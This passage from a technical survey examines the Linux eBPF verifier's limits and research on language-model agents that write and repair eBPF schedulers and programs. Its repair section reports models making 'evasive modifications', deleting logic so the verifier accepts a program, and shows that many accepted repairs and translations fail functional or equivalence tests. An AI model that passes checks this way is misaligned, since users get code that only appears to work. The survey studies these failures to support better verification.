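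- Kernel functions. A program may call only the functions on the list for its type, and some of these come with conditions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a scheduler can't move a task from one of its own queues to a local queue while it holds a lock.
- Alignment. On a pointer whose type requires it, a 4-byte read has to start at a multiple of 4 and an 8-byte read at a multiple of 8.
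- Leaks. A program may not copy kernel addresses to memory that user-space programs can read.

The verifier makes sure that programs change the kernel's own data only through functions that handle simultaneous access. Gbadamosi and colleagues note that it does not look for conflicting accesses to a program's maps, because these can't damage the kernel. Such conflicts matter for schedulers, whose callbacks run on many CPUs at once. If two callbacks add 1 to the same counter in a map at the same moment, one addition can get lost. A scheduler that uses the counter to decide whether any tasks are waiting could then miss a waiting task, even though the verifier had accepted its code.

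### Loops and the limit of one million instructions

The verifier stops and rejects a program once it has analysed one million instructions. This limit applies to the instructions it simulates, not to the program's length, so an instruction simulated on 500 paths counts 500 times. The verifier logs the total, so a developer can see how close a program is to the limit.

Until version 5.3, Linux rejected all loops in eBPF programs, and parts of the kernel's documentation still describe that rule. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* lists the options that have replaced it. The simplest is a bounded loop, in which the verifier simulates every iteration until the loop ends. A loop with 20 instructions and 100 iterations uses at least 2,000 of the million instructions the verifier allows. A loop that runs once for every byte of a network packet could need 65,535 iterations, because the packet's length is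 a 16-bit number. At 20 instructions per iteration, that comes to 1.3 million, so the verifier rejects the loop even though it would always end, unless the programmer limits the number of iterations with a test like the one in the array example.

Since Linux 5.17, a program can instead pass the loop body to a kernel function called `bpf_loop`, which runs it at most 8,388,608 times. The verifier therefore doesn't have to simulate each iteration to show that the loop ends.

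Version 6.4 added iterators, which a program uses by requesting items from the kernel until it receives null. At each request, the verifier simulates both outcomes. If the kernel returns null, the loop is over and the verifier continues with the rest of the program. If the kernel returns an item, the verifier simulates the body of the loop and arrives at the same request again. Once its records there match ones it has already saved, further iterations can't reveal anything new, so the body is safe however often it runs. This check doesn't show that the loop ends, so the verifier relies on a guarantee that the kernel's iterator will eventually return null.

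Branches inside a loop are still a problem because each one can split the simulation on every iteration. Gbadamosi and colleagues call the resulting growth in paths a major limitation of the verifier. A scheduler that searches several queues for the most urgent task has such branches, because it makes comparisons inside a loop.

### Why a program that ends can still take too long

The verifier's limit on analysis originally also served as a rough limit on running time. *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025) recalls that early eBPF programs were short and had no loops, so they could not run for long. Short running times mattered because the kernel calls eBPF programs in the middle of time-sensitive work. Once the verifier no longer had to simulate every iteration, limiting its analysis no longer limited running time. If the body of a `bpf_loop` takes 100 nanoseconds, 8,388,608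 iterations take 0.84 seconds, although the verifier may have analysed only a few hundred instructions.

Kernel developers also added an instruction, `may_goto`, that ends a loop at run time. It allowed about 8 million iterations until Dwivedi (2025) proposed replacing the count with a time limit of 250 milliseconds, so that programs could wait longer for such things as a lock. Dwivedi measured how long empty loops took on an Intel server:

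| Type of loop | Iterations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| `may_goto` with a count | 8,388,608 | 3 ms |
| `may_goto` with a time limit | 589,674,932 | 250 ms |
| numeric iterator | 8,388,608 | 10 ms |

These times are for loops that do nothing, and Dwivedi points out that a loop with a complex body can take longer. The time limit is still in use. In July 2026, Jiang submitted a patch, *bpf, riscv*, that extends it to RISC-V processors.

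For a scheduler, even 250 milliseconds is a long time, about six times the p99 latency of 40.3 milliseconds that Zheng and colleagues measured for EEVDF with schbench. While a `dispatch` callback is looping, its CPU can't start the next task. The verifier would accept such a callback, and only a measurement would reveal the delay.

The kernel can't simply stop a program that takes too long, since the program may be holding a lock that other parts of the kernel need. Alden describes an experimental patch by Juntong Deng that keeps a table of everything a running program has acquired, so that the kernel could release it all and end the program. The patch did not include the code to stop the program. Dwivedi also left a limit on total running time to later work.

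### A callback that returns and a task that never runs

The verifier shows that each callback returns, but not that a task waiting in a queue for a CPU will ever run.

An agent could write a scheduler whose `enqueue` callback puts every waking task into the scheduler's own queue, but leave the `dispatch` callback empty. Both callbacks return almost at once, so the verifier accepts them. Every task that enters the queue stays there until the stall watchdog removes the scheduler.

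Adjusting the existing rules wouldn't close this gap, because the verifier analyses one run of one callback at a time. When `dispatch` reads a number that `enqueue` stored in a map earlier, the verifier treats the number as unknown, so it can't follow a task from one callback to the other. The rule that a program must release its references before it ends wouldn't work for tasks either, because a queued task often has to wait through many calls. The kernel documentation describes such a task as being in the scheduler's "custody", and the verifier doesn't track how long custody lasts.

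Starvation depends on the order of many calls, the number of CPUs and which other tasks are competing. An analysis that rules out starvation has to account for all of these, as proofs about scheduling do. The verifier doesn't have to consider any of them to show that a callback ends.

### One compiled program on one kernel version

The verifier analyses compiled instructions, not the agent's C code. Two compilers, or two versions of the same compiler, can translate the same source into different instructions, and the verifier may accept one result and reject the other. A successful load is therefore evidence only about that compiled file, and a recompiled file has to pass the verifier again.

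The verifier's verdict can also depend on the kernel. Developers often write programs with separate branches for different kernel versions or settings, and the verifier can determine at load time which branches apply and skip the others. On another kernel, the same file may therefore run branches that the first verifier skipped. That kernel's verifier will analyse them when the program loads, but it may reach a different verdict.

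For most eBPF programs, kernel developers promise that later kernel versions will accept whatever earlier versions accepted. The promise doesn't cover kfuncs, the newer type of kernel function that eBPF programs can call. Schedulers need kfuncs to put tasks into queues and move them to a local queue. According to the kernel documentation, sched_ext's interface can change between versions without warning. If a kernel update changes the arguments of one of these functions, the verifier will reject a scheduler that it accepted before the update.

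Even fixes to an existing kernel version can have this effect, and nobody tests for it systematically. *BPF in Stable Kernels, an Update* (Yu, 2026) describes a project that runs eBPF tests every day on seven branches of the kernel, including older versions that still receive fixes. The tests catch faulty fixes, but Yu notes that there is still no check that programs which loaded yesterday still load today with a similar amount of analysis. Work on such a check had begun for Cilium, software that manages network traffic between containers.

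Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an outage in which Cilium's valid networking programs failed to load after a machine rebooted, which cut off the network for an entire cluster. A scheduler that fails to load does less damage because the machine continues with EEVDF, but people who rely on the scheduler's performance may not notice the change at first.

According to the kernel documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. Loading and attaching are separate steps, so a trial load gives the verifier's result without running the program. Loading normally requires administrator rights, which SchedCP's design withholds from the agent. A service can solve this by starting the target's kernel version in a virtual machine and loading the program there, without touching the live machine. Yu's project also runs its tests in virtual machines.

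A copy of the verifier that ran as an ordinary program, outside the kernel, would be more convenient because an agent could use it without special rights and quickly get verdicts for several kernel versions. These verdicts would still be predictions, because the kernel on the live machine runs its own verifier when the program loads. Yu raises the related idea of turning the verifier into a module so that older kernels could use the newest version. The same verifier would then check a scheduler on every machine, although the kernel functions that the scheduler calls could still differ.

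## When the verifier refuses the program: repair by the agent

When the verifier rejects a program, the loader receives an error code and a log. At its most detailed setting, the log gives the verifier's records after every instruction it simulated, and it ends with a short error message. The agent has to work out from this what to change in its source code, which is often difficult because the message refers to the instruction where the analysis stopped, and the mistake may be much earlier.

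Yusheng Zheng, first author of the SchedCP paper, also led *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 235 real rejections. The team built bpfix, a tool that searches the verifier log for the point where the program went wrong, and measured how much it helps language models repair rejected programs.

### A pointer that turned into a number

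One of their cases comes from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A developer wanted to read the destination port of a network packet that uses the UDP protocol. The UDP header follows either an IPv4 header or an IPv6 header, so the program calculates its position in one of two ways. In simplified form:

```c
if (v4)
        udp = v4 + V4_LEN;
else
        udp = v6 + V6_LEN;
if (udp + UDP_LEN > end)
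        return 1;
port = udp->dest;
```

The program checks that the UDP header lies inside the packet before reading from it, as the verifier requires. The verifier still rejected the last line, with the message `R5 invalid mem access 'scalar'`. "Scalar" is the verifier's word for a plain number, so the program was trying to read memory through a register, r5, that did not hold a pointer. The log shows how this happened:

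1. In an earlier record, r5 is a pointer to byte 34 of the packet, and the verifier knows that the packet extends at least to byte 42. That leaves room for the 8-byte UDP header.
2. On another path, r5 is the plain number 40. This is the length of an IPv6 header, without the packet address that should go with it.
3. The bounds check adds 8 and compares 48 with the end of the packet. The verifier allows this, because a comparison doesn't access memory.
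4. The next instruction reads through r5, and the analysis stops.

The compiler had merged the two branches so that the verifier could no longer recognize the pointer. The eventual fix changed the compiler's output without changing the program's logic. An agent that looked only at the verifier's message might add a second bounds check before the last line, but this wouldn't help because r5 would still hold a number.

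bpfix begins with the error message and works out which fact the verifier needed, in this case that r5 was a pointer into the packet. It then goes through the log to find where the program established that fact and where it lost it. Here it points to the change from pointer to number, attributes the problem to the compiler with medium confidence, and suggests deriving the pointer again and rechecking it before the read. If a program never established the fact at all, bpfix recommends adding whatever is missing, such as a null check.

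Another Stack Overflow case ended with the same message for r1 but needed a different repair. That developer had converted an offset into a pointer without adding it to the packet's address. The register had never held a valid pointer, so the source code itself was wrong.

### What the 235 rejections had in common

Zheng and colleagues started with 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub issues, published fixes and the kernel's tests. They rebuilt each program with the same compiler and loaded it into Linux 6.15.11, which rejected 235 of them. They had both the faulty version and the developer's fix for each rejected program, so they could see where the mistake was.

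In 191 cases, the developer had fixed a bug in the program. The other 44 programs had correct source code. For these, the fix was in the compiler or its settings in 18 cases, in the environment in 14, and in the verifier in 12. An agent that assumes its own code is at fault would therefore be wrong in almost one case in five.

The 191 bugs had 12 root causes, ten of them specific to eBPF, so general programming experience is of limited help. Some of the causes involve network packets, which a scheduler does not handle, but others could occur in any eBPF program. In 24 cases the program used a number as an offset or length without limiting its range, in 19 it lacked a null check, and in 15 an index exceeded the size of an array or other object.

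The error codes give little information about the cause. In 47% of the rejections, the kernel returned EINVAL, a generic code for an invalid argument. The messages are more specific, but many are still ambiguous. After masking register numbers and offsets, the researchers counted 82 distinct messages, 15 of which had more than one root cause. The most frequent was the "scalar" message from the UDP case, which appeared in 28 rejections with nine different root causes.

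These proportions come from rejections that people chose to report and from kernel tests that deliberately trigger them. An AI agent writing schedulers may make a different mix of mistakes.

### How well three models repaired rejected programs

The researchers also built a benchmark of 75 repair tasks. They wrote 40 around particular facts the verifier requires and reduced the other 35 from open-source projects such as Cilium. In each task, a language model received a faulty program with either the verifier's raw log or bpfix's explanation. A repair counted only if the program loaded and then passed both a functional test and a test of whether it preserved the meaning of the source. In a second round, the model could try once more after learning about its failure.

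| Model | Raw log, one attempt | bpfix, one attempt | Raw log, with a retry | bpfix, with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 52 |

All three models repaired more programs with bpfix than with the raw log. For GLM 5.2, however, a second attempt helped more than bpfix's better explanation. It repaired 47 programs with the raw log and two attempts, and 38 with bpfix and one attempt. The second attempt also reduced bpfix's advantage for this model from ten programs to five. An agent that can load its program repeatedly may therefore depend less on the quality of the message than the one-attempt results suggest.

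The next table shows the first stage at which each single attempt failed. Each row adds up to 75.

| Model and input | No program returned | Did not compile | Rejected by the verifier | Failed the functional test | Failed the test of meaning | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, raw log | 3 | 7 | 62 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, bpfix | 0 | 14 | 39 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, raw log | 0 | 3 | 19 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
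| Qwen3.6 27B, bpfix | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2, raw log | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| GLM 5.2, bpfix | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 38 |

The smallest model's programs seldom passed the verifier, and three of the raw logs were too long for that model to process. The two larger models' programs usually passed, and most of their failures came later.

According to the paper, the models have 3 to 27 billion parameters, which is small to mid-sized by 2026 standards. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

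### Results with stronger models

Kernel developer Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi tested stronger models while building similar explanations into the verifier itself. *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* (2026) records this change, which Linus Torvalds merged in August for Linux 7.3. For selected types of error, the verifier's log now ends with a report that gives the rule the program broke, the reason, the source line, the earlier events that led to the failure and a suggested repair.

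In another of Dwivedi's examples, the "scalar" message has a different cause. The program obtained a valid packet pointer and checked it, but then called a function that can move the packet's data. After the call, the verifier treated the pointer as invalid. The old message referred only to the later write through r7. The new report also shows the function call that made the pointer invalid, and suggests loading and checking the pointer again.

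Dwivedi tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 20 rejected programs from the kernel's tests. The models received either the old log or the new report with each program, and had no access to the verifier. Some models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 15 configurations and 596 answers. An answer counted as a success if it contained a likely fix, and as an exact repair if it also identified the cause and gave a specific change to the source.

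The success rate was about 97% with both the old log and the new report, but the share of exact repairs rose from 72.1% with the log to 82.2% with the report. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, improved most, from 45% to 80%. Opus 4.8 at high effort rose from 70% to 90%, while GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort fell from 85% to 80%, a difference of one program.

These success rates are much higher than those on the bpfix benchmark, but the two tests measure different things. Dwivedi's test graded proposed fixes from 0 to 4 without compiling or loading them, so it doesn't show how often the repaired programs would load and work. The models also saw short excerpts from public kernel tests, which some of them may have encountered in training. The figures come from an earlier version of the change, and two of the 20 programs concern a type of report that Dwivedi later postponed. The results do show that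 strong models can usually explain a rejection, even from the old log.

*MorphSched* provides some evidence from complete schedulers, which its agent wrote with GPT-5.5. In selected test cases, the agent went through 69 rounds of writing and testing. Twelve rounds ended in a compilation error or a rejection by the verifier, and 33 produced a scheduler that ran but missed its performance target. For this agent, getting past the verifier was a smaller obstacle than meeting the performance target.

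### Two bad repair habits

The usual way to repair code with a language model is to return the error message, ask for a new version, and repeat. MorphSched found that this leads to two problems. The model may keep adding checks that might satisfy the verifier, which the paper calls "defensive accumulation", or it may remove or bypass the logic that caused the rejection, which the paper calls "evasive modification".

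The array of 16 priority counters from the previous section illustrates both. The right repair is to test the index `i` once before the read. A model that accumulates checks might test `i` in five places and also check pointers that can never be null. A model that evades the problem might delete the read and treat every counter as zero. The verifier would accept that program, but the scheduler could no longer tell busy priority levels from empty ones.

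Redundant checks are harmful too, because scheduler callbacks run very often and each extra test slightly slows every scheduling decision. The extra branches also lengthen the verifier's analysis, so a program that has grown through many repairs can exceed its limit of one million instructions.

### A repair history with rollback

MorphSched keeps its repair attempts in a graph instead of one long conversation. Each node holds a version of the program and the errors it produced, and each edge is a change the model made to produce a new version. The system checks for loops, in which the same errors return, and for code that keeps growing.

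Suppose version A has a missing null check. The model's repair, version B, fails on an array bound. Version C adds more tests and fails on a lock, and version D is longer still and fails on the array bound again. MorphSched would then proceed as follows:

1. It abandons the branch from B to D, so that the model doesn't spend more effort on it.
2. It summarises the logs of the failed versions in a short description of what the model tried and why it did not work.
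3. It returns to an earlier version that is still usable, in this case A.
4. It asks the model for a different repair of A, and includes the summary as a list of approaches to avoid.

The summary makes the model less likely to repeat the repair that produced B, and the rollback means it doesn't have to build on the unnecessary checks in D.

The graph handles only faults in the implementation. If a scheduler loads and runs safely but performs badly, MorphSched changes the scheduling strategy, because further repairs to the code would not help. The system also tries to prevent rejections. The model writes only four files within a fixed project, and it can consult a database of 58 kernel functions and their arguments. Before compilation, a separate check makes sure that the scheduler's kernel code matches its user-space code.

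To test whether this history helps, MorphSched's designers ran the system on two workloads with both the repair graph and the memory of earlier strategies switched off. The system produced more failed versions on both workloads, and on one its performance also fell sharply before recovering. Because the designers switched off both kinds of memory at once, the experiment can't show how much the repair graph alone contributed. They also don't report how often either bad habit occurred, or how often a rollback led to a successful repair.

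MorphSched's benchmarks would expose an evasive repair if the missing logic mattered for the tested workload, but they could still give a good result if that logic handled a rare situation.

### Accepted programs that do the wrong thing

In the bpfix benchmark, repairs that the verifier accepted were often wrong. With the raw log and one attempt, Qwen3.6 produced 53 accepted programs, and 31 of them failed one of the two later tests. For GLM 5.2, 36 of 64 accepted programs failed. bpfix reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong, but only to 41% for Qwen3.6 and 45% for GLM 5.2. An agent that stopped as soon as its program loaded would have counted all of these failures as successful repairs.

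In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap when agents translated eBPF programs from C to Rust, whose compiler catches more mistakes. As with a repair, the new version must satisfy the verifier and do the same job as the old one. Their system, Heimdall, can prove whether it does. The table gives results for 51 programs, first for agents working unaided and then for the same agents with Heimdall's checks and feedback.

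| Model | Unaided: accepted by the verifier | Unaided: proved equivalent | With Heimdall: accepted | With Heimdall: proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 10 | 51 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 11 | 51 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 6 | 51 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 8 | 51 | 44 |

The verifier accepted 71 to 96% of the unaided translations, but only 12 to 22% were equivalent to the original. The unaided agents stopped when they believed their translation was correct.

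Some of the differences matter more than others. In 36% of the equivalence failures across all the experiments, the translation stored the wrong value in a map or stored none. In another 27%, the two versions kept their data in different places, such as one in a map and the other in a global variable. One program was too complex for Heimdall to analyse, and it counts as a failure for every model.

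### How Heimdall proves that two programs are equivalent

Heimdall compares the compiled programs by symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknown values in place of actual inputs. For each path through the program, it records the condition for taking that path and the results at the end.

Suppose the original program adds 1 to a counter for every packet longer than 100 bytes, and the translation also counts packets of exactly 100 bytes. Tests with packets of 60 and 1,500 bytes would not reveal the mistake. Heimdall treats the length as an unknown L and the counter's starting value as c:

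| | Counter ends as c + 1 if | Counter ends as c if |
|---|---|---|
| Original | L > 100 | L ≤ 100 |
| Translation | L ≥ 100 | L < 100 |

It then uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to search for an input that gives different results. Z3 returns L = 100. The agent receives this counterexample and can use it to correct the comparison.

In general, Heimdall tries to establish the following for every input x, every map m and every key k:

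safe(x) ⇒ out_C(x) = out_Rust(x) and map_C(m, x, k) = map_Rust(m, x, k)

Here "out" is the program's return value and the events it sends to user space, and "map" is whether the map has an entry for the key at the end of the run and, if so, the entry's value. If Z3 shows that no input breaks this rule, the two programs are equivalent.

The condition safe(x) limits the proof to runs in which every call to a kernel function succeeds and memory the program has not initialised contains zeros. Dasu and colleagues chose these conditions so that a Rust version could handle errors that the C version ignored and still count as equivalent.

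*Kgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier language-model agent that writes eBPF programs from instructions in English. It used symbolic execution and repeated feedback to bring the program closer to what the user asked for.

### When the original is wrong

When the translation and the original program behave differently, either one may be wrong, so Heimdall passes each counterexample to a language model, which decides where the fault is. This process uncovered nine bugs in widely used eBPF programs. The verifier had accepted all nine programs, and developers have since fixed eight of the bugs. Two of the nine bugs exposed kernel addresses to user space.

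Another bug was in BMC, a program that speeds up Memcached by answering some requests inside the kernel. Parts of BMC run when packets arrive, and others run when packets leave. A return value of 2 lets an arriving packet through but discards a departing one. BMC returned 2 in both cases, which the verifier permits. A translation or repair that exactly preserved the original behaviour would have kept this bug.

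On the full set of 115 programs, Heimdall with Claude Opus 4.6 produced 109 translations that it proved equivalent to the originals, at an average cost of $3.04 each. It partly proved equivalence for three others and could not finish analyzing the last three. Dasu and colleagues also ran ten of the translations alongside the original C programs, and the results matched in all 1,000 trials. However, seven of the ten were clearly slower than the C versions, and the slowest took 1.89 times as long per run.

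None of the 115 programs is a CPU scheduler. Schedulers would also rely more on one of Heimdall's weaker checks, because their callbacks often share counters across CPUs. Special instructions make this sharing safe, but Heimdall checks whether a translation has lost any only by comparing how many each version contains. Heimdall also needs an existing program to compare against, and there isn't one when an agent writes a scheduler from scratch.

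## How far the verifier's verdict can be trusted

The verifier can reject a safe program (a false rejection) or accept an unsafe one (an unsound acceptance). A false rejection, like the 44 rejections of correct code that Zheng and colleagues found, mostly wastes time. An unsound acceptance is more serious because the kernel then runs the unsafe program with full privileges, and the later stages in SchedCP mainly check for scheduling faults.

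### Two writes that always fit

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give a short example of a false rejection. A program puts two stack traces, which are lists of the functions that were running, one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form:

```c
u = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, ...);
if (u < 0)
        return 0;
bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + u, 800 - u, ...);
```

The kernel function `bpf_get_stack` writes at most as many bytes as the size passed to it, and returns the number written or a negative error code. If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and has room for 500. The space for the second trace ends at byte 800 whatever the length of the first, so the program is safe.

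The verifier rejects it at the second call. After the test for a negative value, the interval for `u` is 0 to 800. The verifier then works out the start and the length of the second write separately:

| | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second write, `u` | 0 | 800 |
| Its maximum length, `800 - u` | 0 | 800 |
| End of the write, as the verifier calculates it | 0 | 1,600 |
| End of the space in any real run | 800 | 800 |

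A write could reach byte 1,600 only if `u` were 800 and 0 at the same time. The verifier can't rule this out because it tracks each register separately and can't record that two registers always add up to 800. More powerful analyses track such relationships, but Cai and colleagues consider them too slow and too large to put in the kernel.

### How developers work around false rejections

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* examines 72 changes that developers made to three eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, because the verifier had rejected safe code. Its table totals 74 because it also includes two cases that other research projects reported.

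| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Rewriting source code so that the compiler produces instructions the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changing code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewriting a standard function | 1 |

BMC, which answers Memcached requests inside the kernel, logically needs two eBPF programs, one for arriving packets and one for departing ones. Its developers had to split it into seven to stay within the verifier's limits, which have since risen. The seven programs pass intermediate results to one another through maps. In Cilium, the compiler copied a packet address with a 32-bit instruction, and the verifier then treated the address as a plain number. The developers replaced one line of C with hand-written assembly to stop the compiler from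 using that instruction.

The researchers found these changes by searching the projects' histories for keywords, and none of the three projects is a scheduler. The changes therefore show what kinds of workaround developers use, but their counts don't indicate how often an AI-written scheduler would need one.

### Proving the missing fact outside the kernel

A logic solver, like the one Heimdall uses, can easily prove that the second write in the 800-byte example stays within the buffer. But solvers are too large to run in the kernel. Sun writes in *bpf*, a set of patches posted to the kernel's mailing list in November 2025, that they have more than 500,000 lines of code. Sun's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) leaves the solver outside the kernel and requires it to supply a proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines.

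BCF starts work only when the verifier is about to reject a program:

1. The verifier traces back from the failing instruction to find the earlier instructions that determined the value in question.
2. It goes through those instructions again and records the exact calculation, such as "800 minus `u`", in place of a range.
3. It writes down the fact it needs as a logical formula, saves its progress and returns the formula to the loader in user space.
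4. The loader gives the formula to a solver, cvc5, which searches for a proof.
5. The loader submits the proof to the kernel. The checker goes through it step by step and confirms that each step applies one of about 50 permitted rules correctly.
6. If the proof is valid, the verifier corrects its record and continues from where it stopped. Otherwise, it rejects the program.

The formula describes what would have to be true for the program to be unsafe. If P is what the verifier knows about the path and C is the safety condition, the formula is P ∧ ¬C, or "P holds and C fails". For the second write this means:

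0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800

The solver has to prove that no value of u satisfies both parts. Its proof for this program has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Twenty steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and establish that the second write starts at byte u. The proof then cancels u against −u to show that the write's limit is exactly byte 800. The formula requires the end to be greater than 800, so it can't be satisfied and the unsafe case can't occur.

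The same method can show that no real run takes a certain path. One networking program in Sun's collection tests whether a value is 6 and later tests it again. The verifier tracks the value as an interval from 0 to 255, which can't exclude 6 alone, so it loses the result of the first test. It then follows an impossible path on which the value is first not 6 and later 6, finds an error there, and rejects the program.

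With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took up to about three seconds on the largest. Alexei Starovoitov, a kernel developer who replied to the patches, pointed out that many of the failures were similar. Sun agreed, and explained that the collection came from compiling the same source code with different compilers and settings. Sun had cut the original 1,588 files to 512 by removing those that led to the same analysis, but the 79% still covers many variants of a smaller number of programs.

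Cai and colleagues describe a related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, that prepares the proofs during compilation and stores them in the program's file, so the machine that loads the program doesn't need a solver.

### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

The checker has to be correct, because anyone who can load a program can also supply a false proof. Cai and colleagues set out to describe BCF's checker in precise mathematical terms, and found 13 bugs in it:

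| Class of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Proof steps that the checker accepted without checking | 1 |
| Rules that allowed false conclusions | 6 |
| Missing checks on a rule's inputs | 4 |
| Memory errors in the checker itself | 2 |

The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the proofs from BCF's own evaluation, and the 33-step proof above contains at least one. The conclusions in ordinary proofs were still correct, because the solver had derived them properly. But Cai and colleagues confirmed that a kernel with BCF's checker also accepts forged proofs, so BCF, which was meant to reduce false rejections, could let an unsafe program through.

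Their replacement, Keel, accepts proofs in the same format. Cai and colleagues first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. They then wrote a version in a restricted form of C and proved that this version accepts a proof only if the Lean version does. Keel guarantees three things for every possible input:

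- It accepts a proof only if the unsafe case is impossible.
- It makes no memory errors and releases all the memory it uses, even if the kernel refuses a request for more memory partway through.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input. Before each operation whose cost depends on the input, Keel subtracts that cost from a fixed budget, and it rejects the proof if the budget runs out.

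These guarantees depend on parts that Cai and colleagues did not prove correct, including the C compiler, their description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, and a 268-line program that prints the C code. They also depend on the verifier, which writes the formula to be proved. If the verifier leaves out part of the safety condition, Keel will still check the proof correctly, but the proof will not cover the missing part.

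Keel and BCF's checker both take 12 to 13 microseconds on 98.6% of the proofs. On the rest, the median is 55 microseconds for Keel and 110 for BCF's checker. Keel uses somewhat more memory, with a peak of 13 kilobytes on the median proof compared with 10 for BCF's checker. Kernels with either checker loaded the same 1,226 of the 1,588 program files and rejected the other 362. Keel also processed 64 million randomly altered proofs without crashing, hanging or leaking memory.

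Most of the effort went into the proofs about Keel. The proof that the C version matches the Lean version takes 52,398 lines for about 6,600 lines of C, and the proof of the time and memory limits takes another 12,863. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write these proofs and the checker's C code, so Keel is partly AI-written kernel code. Cai and colleagues did not have to trust the AI tools to get the proofs right, because Lean checks every step. Later additions took less work. The researchers added 13 rules, with a median of 35 lines of Lean per rule, without having to change any of the C functions.

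### A safe language in place of the verifier

Rex addresses false rejections by doing without the verifier. Developers write their kernel code in Rust, and the compiler rejects code that uses the language's "unsafe" features, which would bypass its memory checks. Rust programmers already follow the compiler's rules, so they don't need to learn the verifier's partly undocumented ones as well. BMC takes 326 lines in Rex, compared with 513 lines of C for eBPF, and does not have to be split into seven programs.

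Rex leaves some checks until the program runs. If the program tries to read past the end of an array, for example, Rust detects this and Rex ends the program. Rex records every lock and kernel object the program obtains, so that it can release them before ending the program. Timers on each CPU interrupt programs that run too long. If a program is inside a kernel function when its time runs out, Rex waits for that function to return before ending the program.

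Rex's run-time checks had little effect on overall speed. With eight CPU cores, BMC handled 1.98 million requests per second in Rex and 1.92 million in eBPF. Taking and releasing a lock was slower in Rex, at 183 nanoseconds compared with 130 in eBPF.

With Rex, safety depends on the Rust compiler, which is larger than the verifier, and on 360 lines of unsafe Rust that connect programs to the kernel. A compiler bug could therefore have the same effect as the verifier accepting an unsafe program. An agent also can't yet use Rex to write a sched_ext scheduler, because Rex supports only five other types of eBPF program.

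### Where the known vulnerabilities are

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collects about 2,800 cases of eBPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025, drawn from kernel fixes, automated test reports and public vulnerability records. The largest share was in the runtime, the code that eBPF programs use while they run, such as maps and kernel functions. Typical causes were memory errors, conflicts between CPUs, and objects that the kernel released too early or too late. The verifier and the just-in-time compiler accounted for fewer cases.

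The verifier doesn't analyse the kernel functions that a scheduler calls, so a fault in one of them can crash the kernel even when the verdict on the scheduler's own code is correct.

The low number of verifier bugs found is weaker evidence that the verifier is reliable than it seems. Chen and colleagues also studied Syzkaller, a tool that tests the kernel with large numbers of generated inputs, on Linux 5.10. It reached code in the runtime, the verifier and the compiler, but most of what it found was a small group of runtime failures. Some of the difference in bug counts between the components may therefore reflect which bugs the tools are good at finding.

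Bugs in the verifier can also break memory safety, which the verifier is meant to guarantee. Dasu and colleagues list nine classes of faulty program that the verifier accepted on a 6.8 kernel, and some of them follow the patterns of past verifier vulnerabilities that violated memory safety.

### Formal checks of the range analysis

Researchers have checked the verifier's range calculations more thoroughly than any other part of it. Suppose a register holds a value from 2 to 6 and the program adds 10. The new range should be 12 to 16. If a bug made the verifier calculate 12 to 15 instead, it might approve a memory access that is safe only up to 15, even though the register could hold 16 when the program runs. The calculation is sound if, for every range the verifier could start with and every value x in that range, the new range includes x + 10. Every other operation must meet the corresponding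 condition.

There are too many records and values to try them all. Instead, a tool called Agni translates the verifier's C code into logical formulas, and the solver Z3 searches for a record and a value that break the rule. If Z3 shows that none exist, the operation is sound for every input.

In *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier*, Agni's developers report checking 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and finding 27 previously unknown bugs. Other patches had since fixed these bugs. In version 5.19, the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of bitwise AND, OR and XOR were unsound when Agni checked them on their own, but the range analysis as a whole was sound.

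For a while, the verifier became too complicated for Agni. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Agni* lists how long the check took for each kernel version:

| Kernel version | Time to check |
|---|---|
| 4.14 | 2.5 hours |
| 5.13 | 10 hours |
| 5.19 | 36 hours |
| 6.4 | several weeks |
| 6.5 to 6.8 | no result before the time limit |

Chaignon (2024) reports that checking the analysis in smaller parts cut Agni's running time to minutes in most cases. Developers can now run Agni regularly on new kernel versions and find errors before many machines use the code. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that Agni's proofs for arithmetic and jump instructions extend to a pre-release version of Linux 7.1. That version still stored ranges as separate intervals, so the circular numbers that replaced them need their own proofs.

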